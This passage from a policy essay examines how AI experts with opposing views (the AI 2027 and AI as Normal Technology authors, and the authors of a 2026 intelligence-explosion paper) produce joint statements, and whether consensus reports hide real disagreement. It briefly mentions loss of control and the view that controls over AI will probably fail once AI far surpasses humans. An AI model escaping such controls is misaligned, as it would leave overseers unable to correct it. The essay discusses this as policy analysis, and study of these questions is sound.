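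The agreement would not settle how the regulator should divide its investigators between discrimination and near misses, and the old dispute could return over that. Stix and Maas acknowledge this weakness. People who have never discussed their reasons can't easily predict when their alliance will break down. They may also stop talking when further argument might have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas think the worst result would be agreement on a principle such as responsible development, which would hide the disagreement without producing a rule.

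People can keep a minority view under such an agreement because the text doesn't include anyone's reasons for supporting it. The best example involving government is the coalition that helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, though it only had to get a clause removed. Getting new measures adopted is harder. Stix and Maas note that people with near-term and long-term concerns had worked together for years on military uses of AI. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and had produced no treaty a decade later, although opposition from military powers explains that better than any division among researchers.

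### Texts that opponents write together

Two widely read and opposed accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* described a rapid rise to superintelligence, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, predicted gradual change like that brought by electricity. That July, authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. They were surprised to find hardly any. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed 11 points they all accepted in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, four of which are in the table. "Strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

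| What both sides accept | Kapoor and Narayanan's view | The *AI 2027* authors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | It is not coming any time soon | Their median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| AI may soon match experts on most existing tests | The tests are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job | Some of the tests are important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research |
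| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should not rely on it alone | Other ways of controlling AI will help | Other controls will probably fail once AI far surpasses humans |
| Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous | Bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data could prevent rapid improvement | Automated research could well cause it |

This format preserves minority views because each side's reasons appear beside the shared claim. The authors also give readers some idea of what would prove them wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start improving themselves.

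The two sides did not reach a compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground was hard to find. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of their claims, including that governments should give speculative risks a low priority. The 11 points don't settle whether governments should do so, which a minister with a limited budget would want to know.

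The statement was meant to encourage legislation that makes sense however fast AI develops, such as rules on transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. California had enacted versions of the transparency and whistleblower rules six weeks earlier, so the statement can't be credited with those. It may be more useful as a defence against people who treat disagreement as a reason to abandon all caution, which is close to how Lofgren and Eshoo had used disagreement. One reader thanked the authors for "removing ammunition" from such people.

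*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question on which those two groups disagreed most. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that improve AI compress years of progress into months or less. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported its release on 28 September. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and Samuel Hammond of a right-leaning think tank. The company authors signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026).

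The argument starts from the claim that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands now working on the most advanced AI, because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, the governance institute where Chan works, cites Anthropic's report that its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The authors accept that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns to research might prevent an intelligence explosion. They argue only that governments should prepare for one, and people with quite different estimates of its probability can endorse that.

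Their proposals are much more specific than the 2023 sentence about extinction. They include auditors inside the leading companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI is doing, limits on how fast capabilities grow, the power to stop high-stakes experiments, and emergency plans.

However, the authors are not really opponents, since they all thought the danger serious enough to write about, despite their different employers and interests. The Romanian report *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, from HotNews.ro, notes that LeCun took no part, and neither did Narayanan or Kapoor. The doubts in the paper therefore come from people who take the risk seriously, not from anyone who rejects it.

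Eight of the paper's 22 authors also helped to write, advise on or review the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio and Sören Mindermann, the paper's last-named author, had prominent roles in that report and in both Singapore documents. An official who receives all four documents is therefore not getting four independent opinions.

It is too early to say much about the paper's influence. Trump and the six companies signed their accord the next day, too soon for the paper to have affected it. Trahan's later draft of the FRONTIER Act would require audits when AI systems help to build their successors, which is close to what the authors wanted. But Amodei had called for outside evaluators two weeks before the paper appeared, so Trahan could have got the idea from him or elsewhere.

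### The case against manufactured consensus

In 2006 the philosopher of science John Beatty described how experts can mask their disagreement in a report they all endorse. He studied a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1955 to advise on radiation. They disagreed about how much genetic damage it would do but worried that saying so would weaken their authority. Their 1956 report recommended a single limit on the average dose people should receive by age 30. Beatty explained that a group can jointly accept a position that its members do not all believe. Readers may then mistake the result of a negotiation for a shared scientific judgement. A policymaker who knows that experts do this has another reason to be suspicious of unanimity.

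Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues found a related problem in *Discerning Experts* (2019), a study of assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and rising seas. Scientists preparing the IPCC's 2007 report could not agree on how quickly ice sheets might slide into the sea. The report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century and noted that this excluded any future acceleration in ice flow. A reader who missed the note would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case, although the omitted process was a main reason to fear a larger rise. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought that assessors should not set out to produce a consensus, though they may find one.

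A report on AI would repeat this mistake if it described misuse and job losses in detail but passed over loss of control because its authors disagreed about it. Bengio and colleagues avoided this by giving loss of control its own section. The Singapore documents are at greater risk of this omission because their writers looked for points of broad agreement.

Another objection is that some conflicts between safety and ethics researchers are real conflicts of value. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to bridge the two fields without "flattening or suppressing unresolvable disagreement". They accept that merging the communities or their worldviews may be undesirable, because separate groups can pursue different lines of inquiry. They also warn that fields which merely coexist can show regulators a united front while neglecting problems that fall between them, or adopt each other's language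 without changing what they do.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a limited budget on people whom AI is harming now or on preventing a possible catastrophe, and better communication won't remove that conflict. A joint statement that both sides can sign will probably leave the choice out. Someone in a finance ministry then has to choose without hearing either side's reasons.

Defenders of these documents can reply that an orderly account of disagreement may earn trust. Readers who learn how many experts hold each view, why they hold it and what would change their minds may see the disagreement as part of professional work rather than a feud. The adversarial collaboration between worried experts and sceptics showed that opponents can produce such an account, and the common-ground statement showed that they can do it in a few pages.

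The evidence that readers would respond well to reports that present disagreement openly is mostly indirect. At the Paris climate conference, policymakers moved further towards the forecasts when they saw each model's estimate. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants, on how people react when a source admits uncertainty about a fact. Trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. That is a good reason for the next International AI Safety Report to replace "some experts" with percentages where surveys exist. But these studies tested reactions to uncertain numbers, not to experts who reject each other's conclusions.

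These experiments also measured immediate reactions, whereas the reply depends on what happens later. When the majority turns out to be wrong, a field that published its dissents should lose less credibility than one that hid them. Researchers could test this by giving officials a report with or without the dissenting views, telling them later that the majority was wrong, and asking whether they would consult the same experts again.
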